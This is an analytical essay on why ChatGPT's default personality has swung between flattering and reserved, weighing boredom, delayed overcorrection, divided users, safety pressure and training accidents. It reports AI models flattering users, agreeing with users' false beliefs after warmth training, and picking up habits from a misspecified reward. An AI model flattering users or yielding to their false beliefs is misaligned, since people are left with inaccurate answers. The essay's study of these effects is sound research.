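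OpenAI warned developers about a similar problem with response length. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that Astra, the version of GPT-6.2 for complex work, writes more concisely by default. OpenAI therefore suggests that developers reconsider prompts that ask for concision. An instruction that made a wordy model pleasant to read could make Astra too terse.

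The evidence for both halves of the episode consists of individual posts, so we don't know how many users either problem affected. The two complaints may also have come from different users, in which case no single rate would satisfy everyone.

Even so, the episode is the clearest example of an overcorrection, because OpenAI has admitted it. It also happened quickly. Between September and late November, the main chat model for paying users changed from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 and then to GPT-6.2.

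### ChatGPT has more than one default

The table lists a single default persona for all ChatGPT users, although different users often have different models on the same day. In October 2026, paying users got GPT-6 Sol, and free users got a smaller model called GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe new features such as calculators and games inside answers, but not the tone of either model.

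The default can also depend on what someone is doing. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, it limited the new version to ordinary chats and left the model unchanged in Codex, its coding tool, and in Work, which handles longer tasks. It similarly released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for the Chat tab, optimised for everyday conversation (Europa Press, *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas*, 2026).

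ChatGPT's personality could even change within a day, because people who used up their allowance of GPT-5.5 Instant in June 2026 continued with a smaller, older model, GPT-5.3 Instant Mini. A user who noticed ChatGPT becoming stiffer after reaching the limit might have thought that OpenAI had changed its personality. In July, OpenAI replaced the smaller model with one that it said was better at judging tone and less repetitive.

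OpenAI has tried to make some of these differences less noticeable. It said in *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026) that a single model would now give paying users both quick and carefully reasoned answers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted both kinds of answer to feel as if they came from one model rather than two with different tones.

OpenAI has also given users more alternatives to ChatGPT's default personality. It offered four preset personalities in August 2025 and at least seven by November. In December, it added settings to increase or reduce warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headings and lists, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports. But in March 2026, it removed the Nerdy preset and moved its users to the default.

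These settings make complaints harder to interpret. People who find the default too warm may turn its warmth down instead of complaining, and a company could wrongly conclude that they like the default.

Some changes also go unannounced for weeks. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on an answer because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. It accidentally shortened the Extended setting too, which people choose for more thorough answers. OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February and explained what had happened. The change affected how long the model thought, not its tone, but an accidental change in tone could be even harder to spot.

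### A trend across 100 models

Measuring what models write avoids many of these problems. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year of release (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

This is strong evidence that leading models as a group became more inclined to act like a friend. It covers far more than ChatGPT and doesn't rely on companies' descriptions or on complaints. But the scores depend on GPT-4.1's judgment, so they would be misleading if it consistently mistook some newer writing style for friendliness.

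We can infer less from the trend about any one assistant. If an assistant scored 4 in 2023, 7 in 2024 and 6 in 2025, a straight line fitted to its scores would rise by a point a year, even though the score fell in the last year. The average can also rise without any company changing its own assistant. Suppose one company's models always score 4 and another's always score 7. If three of the four models released in 2023 come from the first company, and three of the four released in 2025 come from the second, the average rises from 4.75 to 6.25.

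ChatGPT's changes in late 2025 fit the trend toward friendlier models, but GPT-5's reserved manner at launch does not. The data end in 2025, before OpenAI began to make ChatGPT more restrained, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

Other companies' instructions to their assistants can show the direction in which an assistant's personality changed, but not how much it changed. Anthropic, for instance, has told Claude to be warm and brief and to use few emojis, which sounds similar to what OpenAI has been aiming for. But two assistants with similar instructions can behave quite differently. A chronology of ChatGPT also can't show whether Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Meta AI or Microsoft's Copilot changed in the same direction or at the same times.

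Researchers could use Kirk and colleagues' method to track each of these assistants separately. They would need to give every release the same prompts and have the same judge score the replies for warmth, length, emojis and use of names. They would also have to test the app itself, because the model alone would lack the system prompt that OpenAI used to change GPT-5.2's personality. They would have to test ChatGPT's models promptly, because OpenAI generally keeps a model in the app for only 90 days after releasing its successor.

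### Few reversals to reason from

The clearest reversals have been in warmth. In the six table entries that concern it, GPT-5 seemed colder than GPT-4o, the next three changes made ChatGPT warmer or more conversational, and the last two made it more restrained. The direction changed twice out of a possible five times.

This is about what we would expect from chance. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each of the six changes, there would be 2.5 reversals on average, and two or fewer half the time. The February and March changes may not have reduced warmth, in which case there was only one reversal.

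Formatting shows the most consistent direction, with five announcements of simpler or less cluttered answers. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. But OpenAI is unlikely to advertise more clutter, so the trend may be in its announcements rather than in ChatGPT's behavior. The best-supported trend is still the rise in relationship-seeking across many companies' models up to 2025.

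OpenAI clearly changed course over ChatGPT's manner in only about four episodes: the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, GPT-5's reserve, GPT-5.2's overbearing tone and the use of names. ChatGPT went from overusing names to hardly using them, then to using them more naturally, but these two reversals belong to the same episode. The possible reversals in caution and follow-up offers are too uncertain to add much.

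Even these four episodes may not be independent. OpenAI released GPT-5 a little over three months after withdrawing the flattering update, so some of GPT-5's reserve may have been a reaction to the earlier mistake. If so, the first two episodes were part of a single correction, leaving three independent episodes.

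## Is the search for novelty what causes the swings?

Boredom is probably not the main cause of the reversals that OpenAI has explained, because users usually objected to a new manner within days or weeks, too soon to have tired of it. OpenAI may instead have overcorrected for its mistakes, different groups of users may have complained in turn, lawsuits and concerns about mental health may have affected ChatGPT's tone, or training may have changed it by accident. Several of these causes seem to have worked together.

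### Overcorrection needs no change in taste

Suppose users always want the same amount of warmth, and *x* is an assistant's error, positive if it is too warm and negative if it is too cold. Each release corrects a fraction *k* of the error. If the company always corrected the latest error, the error after the next release would be (1 − *k*)*x*, and the assistant would overshoot only if *k* were more than 1.

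However, companies sometimes understand a problem too late to fix it in the next model. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5, for example, when it found out why its models kept mentioning goblins, so GPT-5.5 had the same habit. Suppose, then, that each release corrects the error seen one release earlier:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − *kx*ₙ₋₁

The first two releases both have an error of 1, because the company finished the second before it heard complaints about the first. If *k* is 0.8, the third release has an error of 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, which is close to ideal. But the company adjusts the fourth in response to complaints about the second, which was much too warm. The fourth release's error is 0.2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so the assistant is now too cold.

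| *k* | Release 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.76 | −0.28 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 |

The path oscillates when *k* is more than 1/4. To see why, look for a path on which each error is *r* times the one before. Putting this into the equation gives *r*² − *r* + *k* = 0, so

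*r* = (1 ± √(1 − 4*k*))/2

If *k* is 1/4 or less, *r* is a real number between 0 and 1, and the error fades steadily. Above 1/4, the formula contains the square root of a negative number, and the error swings from one side to the other. Each release multiplies the size of the swings by √*k*, so they shrink if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. When *k* is 0.8, a full swing there and back takes between six and seven releases and is about half the size of the one before.

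Even if a company never tries to remove more than 80% of an error, its users would complain about too much warmth, then too little, then too much again, although what they want never changes. Unlike in the boredom model, how long they have used each persona makes no difference.

Longer delays make overshooting easier. If each release responds to the error from two releases earlier, the path oscillates once *k* exceeds 4/27, or about 15%, and the swings grow once it exceeds about 62%. Delays can also be irregular. *Iterative oscillation tests for difference equations with several non-monotone arguments* (2016) includes an example with delays of one, two and four steps, where correcting 18% of the error is enough to cause oscillation.

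The swings in the table start with a single mistake, but if each release also adds a new random error, the swings never die out. With *k* at 0.8, the assistant's typical distance from the ideal would be about twice the size of a typical new error. Someone looking at a few years of releases could then see irregular swings that neither grow nor shrink, and might easily mistake them for changing fashions.

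The model applies best to habits that a company has to correct through training. A company can change a system prompt within days, so the delay may be close to zero, and the change then overshoots only if it corrects more than the whole error. OpenAI's instruction to use people's names less, which Keverenge describes, may be an example of such a change.

### Different users can complain in turn

Different people may have found ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025 and too cold in August. After the April episode, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default couldn't suit all 500 million of its weekly users. It later said it brought back GPT-4o because of feedback from a "subset" of paying users.

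Suppose half of an assistant's users want a warmth of 2 and the other half want 9, and people complain if the default is more than 3 points from what they want. When the default is 9, the first group complains. If the company then lowers it to 2, the second group complains. A company that only counted complaints might think its users had changed their minds, even though nobody's preference had changed.

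A compromise doesn't always help. A default of 5.5 would be 3.5 points from what each group wants, so everybody would complain. If the groups wanted 3 and 8, the same default would be only 2.5 points from each and would satisfy both, so the company could stop changing it. Presets can also help, because people who want a friendlier assistant can choose one without changing it for others.

Researchers could follow individual users to test whether the swings come from boredom or from different users wanting different things. If boredom is the cause, many of the people who reject a persona should have liked it earlier. If users are simply divided, few should complain about both too much warmth and too little. The studies of the campaign to keep GPT-4o can't settle this, because they cover posts from August 2025 onwards and miss the complaints about flattery that spring.

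### How mental-health concerns and lawsuits affected the tone

In October 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). In the same post, which Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* also quotes, he acknowledged that this had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI could now safely relax most of the restrictions and let ChatGPT have more personality.

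This concern had begun months earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems briefed staff on protecting vulnerable users. GPT-5, released in August, was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. OpenAI said the model had improved on sycophancy and unhealthy emotional reliance, and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o.

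Later that August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his own life, sued OpenAI. Gizmodo reports that the restrictions Altman described came after the lawsuit. The suit may have made OpenAI more cautious that autumn, but it can't explain why users found GPT-5 cold when it launched, before the suit.

In September, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch models during emotional conversations. After users reacted strongly, the head of ChatGPT explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system chose a model for each message and that any switch was temporary. Someone who had picked GPT-4o for its manner could therefore get a more careful reply to one message and the usual style for the next.

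OpenAI then updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a test on more than 1,000 conversations in which users seemed emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. The new GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97% of them, up from 50% for the previous model. Most users may have noticed little difference, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test and estimated that only about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment.

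OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, which may be the more lasting change. An assistant that encouraged people to prefer it to their friends would presumably do badly on these tests, even if users loved it.

One of OpenAI's sample replies is to a user who says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model tells them to take slow breaths and reassures them that feeling targeted doesn't mean they are "crazy". This resembles the unprompted reassurance that OpenAI later set out to reduce in GPT-5.3 Instant, which makes it more plausible that safety training had spread language meant for people in crisis to ordinary conversations.

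By October 2026, the agreeable manner had become a legal issue. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accused OpenAI's chatbots of pretending to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Seven other states filed their own suits the same day. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to gain users' trust, and then abused that trust. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for young people and would keep improving them.

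No public evidence shows that these suits have changed the default persona. The complaints about overused names, which led OpenAI to tell ChatGPT to use them less, began before the eight states sued. The suits might instead encourage OpenAI to give teenagers a more restricted assistant, as it had already started to do, and leave the adult default alone.

Safety and legal pressure alone would also tend to make assistants steadily more restrained, so a swing requires some opposing pressure. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and Altman publicly promised more personality. The company could therefore swing back and forth if safety took priority after a tragedy and competition took priority after disappointing usage figures. Bored users could account for some of the disappointing usage, but so could people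 who had disliked the safer model from the first day.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

A persona can also change without anyone wanting it to. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models often used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces this to the training for one of ChatGPT's presets.

OpenAI first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model for verbal tics and included "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, but if it was 4 goblins in every 100,000 replies, the new rate would be 11, which few people would notice.

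The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the Nerdy preset, which told ChatGPT to be playful and acknowledge the world's strangeness, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would have spread the mentions more evenly.

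The preset's instructions explained only part of the difference. OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to compare replies to the same task with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the replies with creatures higher. OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness but had accidentally rewarded mentions of goblins too.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. Yet as training went on, goblins also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. If they doubled from 2% to 4% of Nerdy replies, for instance, they might also double from 0.02% to 0.04% of other replies. OpenAI then trained models to imitate some of earlier models' replies, including ones with goblins. This strengthened the habit and helped it spread.

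OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without the preset. OpenAI therefore told the model not to mention goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons in Codex unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

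The case shows that a preset can change the assistant even for people who never select it. This matters for the boredom hypothesis because a company might add presets for users who want variety and expect its default to stay the same. The default could then drift because of how the presets were trained, rather than because most users wanted a change.

Repetition may still have made the goblins annoying. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and that its staff found the creatures funny at first. But the models were also using them more often, so growing irritation doesn't show that people had tired of an unchanged persona. Accidents like this can explain why a persona changes, but they can explain why it would change back only if the company notices and corrects them.

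### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in when people should complain and who should do it.

| Explanation | When complaints start | Who complains | Later swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | After long use of an unchanged persona | Mainly long-standing and heavy users | Continue at about the same size |
| Overcorrection | At once | Newcomers as well as old users | Shrink if corrections are moderate |
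| Divided users | Right after each change | The group that lost its preferred style | Continue until each group has its own setting |
| Safety and legal pressure | Right after restrictions tighten | Mainly users who don't need the protection | Follow incidents and lawsuits |
| Accidents of training | As soon as the habit is noticeable | Anyone who encounters it | No regular pattern |

If users complain because they are bored with the persona, their complaints should also ease after a break, whereas a month away shouldn't help if the persona was too cold from the start.

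People can quickly spot a conspicuous change in tone. For example, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes how its writer noticed in August 2026 that ChatGPT had started swearing unprompted, and found within days that colleagues and Reddit users had seen the same thing. Subtler habits may take weeks to notice, so late complaints don't prove that users got bored.

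Early complaints don't prove overcorrection either, because people who were attached to the old persona will also object immediately. Newcomers can help separate these explanations, because someone who never used GPT-4o can't miss it but could still find its successor too cold.

### Applying the predictions to ChatGPT

Users' boredom is a poor explanation for the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, because users complained about it right away. OpenAI had not intended the flattery, which was partly an accident of training.

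The version before it was also too flattering, so some users may already have tired of the praise after a month. But after OpenAI restored that version, GPT-4o remained the default for another 100 days. If people were growing tired of its manner, complaints should have increased during May, June and July, but nobody has published a count that would show whether they did. If boredom had been widespread, we wouldn't expect the August campaign to restore GPT-4o, though only a small minority of users took part.

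The complaints about GPT-5 also began immediately, too soon for users to have grown bored with it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who felt bereft when they lost a persona without warning. Attachment to GPT-4o explains much of the reaction, but overcorrection and safety pressure are plausible reasons why GPT-5 was more reserved.

If OpenAI overcorrected, it aimed for a pleasant manner and missed, whereas if it was responding to safety concerns, it may have accepted a less pleasant manner to protect some users. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer eight days after launch, which suggests that it had missed its target. Altman's later statement suggests that OpenAI accepted the tradeoff for at least some of the restrictions that followed.

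The best evidence for overcorrection is that less than three weeks after OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5.1, users were complaining that it was overfamiliar. They may not have been the same users who had wanted more warmth, so the complaints also fit the idea that users are divided.

Boredom is most plausible as an explanation in the case of GPT-5.2. When OpenAI criticised the model's tone in March 2026, people had been reading its replies for up to 82 days, long enough to tire of being told to take a breath. But someone who had only asked about a spreadsheet could find that advice patronising the first time. OpenAI says that feedback led to the change but doesn't say when the complaints began or whether they became more common with use.

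The spread of calming language from safety training could explain this episode without any appeal to boredom. This is still a guess, but the goblin case makes it more credible, because in that case OpenAI measured a habit spreading beyond the setting where training rewarded it.

The record is too short to fit the delayed-correction model to it. In the model, a full swing always takes more than four releases. ChatGPT went from too flattering in April 2025 to too reserved in August and overfamiliar in November. That took five steps if we count every announced change, including the rollback, but two if we count only new models. Five steps would be compatible with delayed corrections, while two would require OpenAI to respond immediately and overcorrect. Without measurements of warmth, we also can't tell whether the swings are shrinking.

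The public evidence is biased towards sudden changes, because people who slowly lose interest may not post about it and companies rarely publish the usage data that might reveal it. Boredom could therefore have influenced some changes without any public evidence of it, especially those for which OpenAI gave no reason or said only that it wanted ChatGPT to be more enjoyable.

OpenAI could check this for GPT-5.2 by counting how many conversations each person had with the model before first complaining about its tone. If the chance of a first complaint was highest in the first few conversations and then fell, the tone was probably wrong from the start. If the chance kept rising among people who had been using the same version for weeks, boredom would explain the complaints much better than it explains the other episodes.

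## Can an assistant's manner change while its character stays fixed?

Training an assistant to use a different tone can also change its values, even if the company doesn't intend it. In the most direct experiment, researchers trained five models to sound warmer, and all five became less accurate and more likely to agree with users' mistakes. The risk is the same whether a company makes its assistant warmer because users are bored or because the last version was too cold.

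### How Anthropic and OpenAI separate values from manner

Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that Claude can be more playful in a casual chat and more precise in a technical one. But its character and values should stay the same, as a person's do when they talk to different people.

However, Anthropic counts warmth, curiosity, playful wit and directness as parts of Claude's character, alongside honesty and ethics. A new release that joked a little less would probably still fit this description, but one that never joked would not. Anthropic doesn't specify how much wit is enough, so it's unclear when a gradual change in manner becomes a change in character. The passage about adapting tone also concerns changes between conversations, not between releases.

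In its Model Spec, OpenAI sorts behaviour by how easily a user can change it. Users and developers can't override some hard rules. Under the spec, defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity should give way only to explicit instructions, while defaults such as tone can also give way to hints. If someone writes in slang, ChatGPT can reply more casually without being asked. But it should still give an honest opinion to someone who obviously hopes to hear that their novel is brilliant, unless they explicitly ask for something else.

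OpenAI kept the distinction between manner and character when it revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI dropped its detailed style rules and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The model can argue for one side if a user asks, but it shouldn't assume they want this just because it would please them.

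An earlier version of the Model Spec covered manner in more detail. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes one section that made warmth and empathy part of the default style and another on formatting. OpenAI has said that a public Spec helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Having fewer rules on style makes it harder for people outside the company to show that a new release has the wrong manner. But if the style does adapt to each person, the default matters less, and a bored user could get a drier assistant without changing anyone else's.

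Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's old and new Specs are philosophically similar, but that the revision widened the contrast with Anthropic, which emphasises character and virtue where OpenAI emphasises principles of action. To check whether character had stayed fixed, OpenAI could therefore test whether a new model follows the same principles as the old one, while Anthropic would also have to judge whether Claude still came across as the same character.

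These provisions cover how a model should treat its users, but do little to limit what the company trains into the next model. The closest to a limit is OpenAI's commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. A change of persona that relieved users' boredom could easily satisfy that commitment.

OpenAI foresaw that warmth and honesty could conflict. It wants the assistant to be polite without telling white lies. Whether a company can train a model to be both warm and honest is an empirical question.

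### Warmer models made more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations between people and AI models and used a model to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models of 8 billion to about 70 billion parameters on the warmer replies. They tested each model before and after this training, using 125 questions about conspiracy theories and 500 questions of each of the other kinds.

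| Questions | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models had got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test, so these are large increases. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.)

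The gap grew when users stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and saying they thought it was London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. When users expressed sadness without a false belief, the gap still widened from 6.8 points to 11.9. Making an assistant warmer may therefore leave it least reliable for the users who most want warmth.

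Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. The team also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations was not itself the problem.

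The rewriting was meant to preserve the content, so the models presumably didn't learn to make mistakes by copying wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship. A model trained on human writing may associate warmth with this habit, so training it to sound warmer may also make it less likely to correct people. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

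Warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so part of what the companies would call character stayed the same. But the warm models were less accurate and less honest with users who were wrong, and both Anthropic and OpenAI treat accuracy and honesty as more than style.

Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm, but errors still rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another when users expressed false beliefs. So a company can't assume a change of tone is harmless just because it didn't retrain the model.

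Still, the experiment is a poor guide to how large the problem would be in a commercial assistant, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained only for warmth, whereas a company can reward accuracy at the same time. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests. The title of the version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026 states that warmth "can" reduce accuracy, as quoted in University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), and that qualified wording seems right.

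Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a company makes a model warmer and then cooler again, as a persona cycle would require. If the added errors disappear with the warmth, a cycle does only temporary harm. But suppose each warmer release adds 7 points to the error rate and each cooler one removes only 5. After three cycles, the assistant would have its original tone but an error rate 6 points higher than at the start.

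### Why one trait can pull another along

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found that training small open models on data meant to bring out one trait often brought out others as well. Some datasets of flawed answers also brought out traits, although they weren't about any trait. To track a trait inside a model, the researchers gave the model opposite instructions, such as to flatter the user and to avoid flattery, and subtracted its average activations in one case from those in the other. The result is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait. How far a model moved along that direction during training correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much of the trait it showed afterwards.

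The directions for two traits in a model's activations can overlap. Suppose *w* is the direction for warmth and *s* the direction for sycophancy, both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.4. Adding 5*w* to the activations then also moves them 5 × 0.4 = 2 units towards sycophancy. A company could cancel this by adding 5*w* − 2*s*, which leaves the position along *s* unchanged but moves the activations only 5 − 2 × 0.4 = 4.2 units towards warmth. In this invented example, preventing the increase in sycophancy reduces the added warmth by about a sixth.

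The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used to make a model friendlier also made it much more sycophantic, so the overlap between the two traits has been seen in practice. Correcting for it might work only in theory, since models don't always behave so predictably. Chen and colleagues had some success with a related method: adding an unwanted trait's vector during training so that the training itself would push the model less in that direction. But they used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and mainly studied malice, sycophancy and making things up, not warmth.

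A similar opposition appears in ordinary use of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* sampled 309,815 conversations in which people had given Claude a subjective task. An automated tool labelled which of 339 values each response expressed. Responses that expressed warmth and encouragement were less likely to express rigour and accuracy, even after the researchers adjusted for the topic, the task and the values the user expressed. The warm responses weren't necessarily wrong, since a comforting reply to someone whose dog has died doesn't need to emphasise accuracy. The four main patterns Anthropic found, including this one, together explain only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, so a trade-off between warmth and rigour accounts for little of the difference between responses.

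### Do values stay put from one release to the next?

Anthropic's constitution sets the same core values for all current Claude models, but the models express somewhat different values. The table compares the values three of them expressed, in standard deviations from the average conversation.

| Model | Leans towards |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Warmth (0.17), deference (0.14), brevity (0.14) |
| Opus 4.6 | Rigour (0.10), deference (0.09), brevity (0.08) |
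| Opus 4.7 | Caution (0.24), depth (0.23) |

On a scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 scored 0.33 standard deviations closer to the caution end than Opus 4.6, the model before it. That difference is small in any single conversation. If scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. But someone who uses the assistant every day would probably notice, and some users did remark that Opus 4.7 hedged more.

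Opus 4.7 was more likely to warn users about risks, criticise their work and admit its own limitations. It's hard to say whether this was a change in manner or in character, because each of these behaviours could reflect a stronger commitment to honesty or just a habit of adding caveats. Anthropic's list of values doesn't separate the two, since it includes honesty and also brevity, which most people would call style.

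The researchers don't know what caused the differences, and Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't deliberately choose some of the variation. Claude also sounds warmer in Hindi and Arabic and more rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different ideas of how good it is. So describing the intended character in one document doesn't guarantee that users get the same character, even from a single release.

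Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that OpenAI published in March 2026, offers more encouraging evidence. The scenarios cover as much of the Model Spec as possible, and successive models complied with it increasingly well. OpenAI thinks most of the improvement is real, although the test slightly favours newer models because it measures older ones against recent policies. ChatGPT's manner swung back and forth during some of the same period. If every change in tone damaged character, we wouldn't expect such steady improvement. But a temporary lapse in honesty, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, might not show up in an overall score.

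### How well character training generalises

If a company can train character deeply enough, later adjustments to tone might not disturb it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) provides some evidence that training can affect behaviour well beyond the situations it covers. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it in a fictional scenario where it faced a dilemma itself. Its rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

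Training the model directly on scenarios like those in the test was less useful, because it improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. The model may have learned what to do in one kind of scenario without learning why, whereas giving advice requires explaining the reasons. If so, a company that wants character to survive a change of persona should spend more effort on the reasons behind its values and less on examples of correct behaviour.

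Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is his judgment, not an experimental result, but he presumably knew about the earlier work. The two are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods generalise from one situation to certain others, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens.

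Poor generalisation affects the fifth premise in two ways. If training on tone also generalises poorly, making an assistant drier in casual chats may not affect its honesty. But if the assistant learned honesty only as a narrow habit, from certain kinds of question, that honesty may never have been firm, and a new persona could bring the assistant into situations that the honesty training didn't cover.

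Deliberate character training often has narrow effects, while warmth training and the reward for the Nerdy preset had broad ones. Part of the reason for this difference may be that researchers are more likely to notice and publish side effects that spread, because they are surprising. We therefore can't tell from a few striking cases how often a change of tone affects character.

### Presets and tone settings

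A company can meet some of the demand for change without changing the assistant's default personality. Bored users can pick another preset or turn down the warmth, and everyone else's assistant can stay the same.

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had sixty participants talk to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 and set eight of its personality traits with five-point sliders. Participants set all eight before a conversation and could then change one per turn. The topics included stress over a deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a difficult team project. Some people kept their settings fairly steady, others adjusted them gradually, and others changed them in response to what the chatbot had just said. Preferences varied with the topic, but people generally wanted the chatbot to be engaging, decent and ready to serve. They valued the control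 and reported greater trust in the chatbot.

This suggests that people want different manners for different tasks, which is a reason to offer settings. It is much weaker evidence that settings relieve boredom. The whole study took about an hour, so nobody had time to tire of a persona, and people using sliders for the first time may change them out of curiosity. A better test would check whether people who can change an assistant's traits still enjoy it more after several months than people who can't.

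The sliders also show that settings can change more than manner. The eight traits included subservience, decency and instability. A user who turns subservience up to five may only want fewer arguments about minor matters such as font sizes, but they may also get an assistant that agrees with their mistakes. Even a warmth slider could reduce accuracy if instructions to be warm lead to more errors, as they did in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. A company can offer such settings, but it should test how truthful the assistant is at both ends of each slider.

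An assistant with seven presets and four settings, each of which can be low, normal or high, has 7 × 3⁴ = 567 possible personas to test. A company could check each setting separately and a sample of combinations, but would miss some odd ones. Training a preset is riskier than writing instructions for it, as OpenAI found when its Nerdy preset's mentions of goblins spread to other responses. Presets also do nothing for the many people who never open the settings, and any boredom those people feel would still show up in the company's data.

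### Keeping old versions

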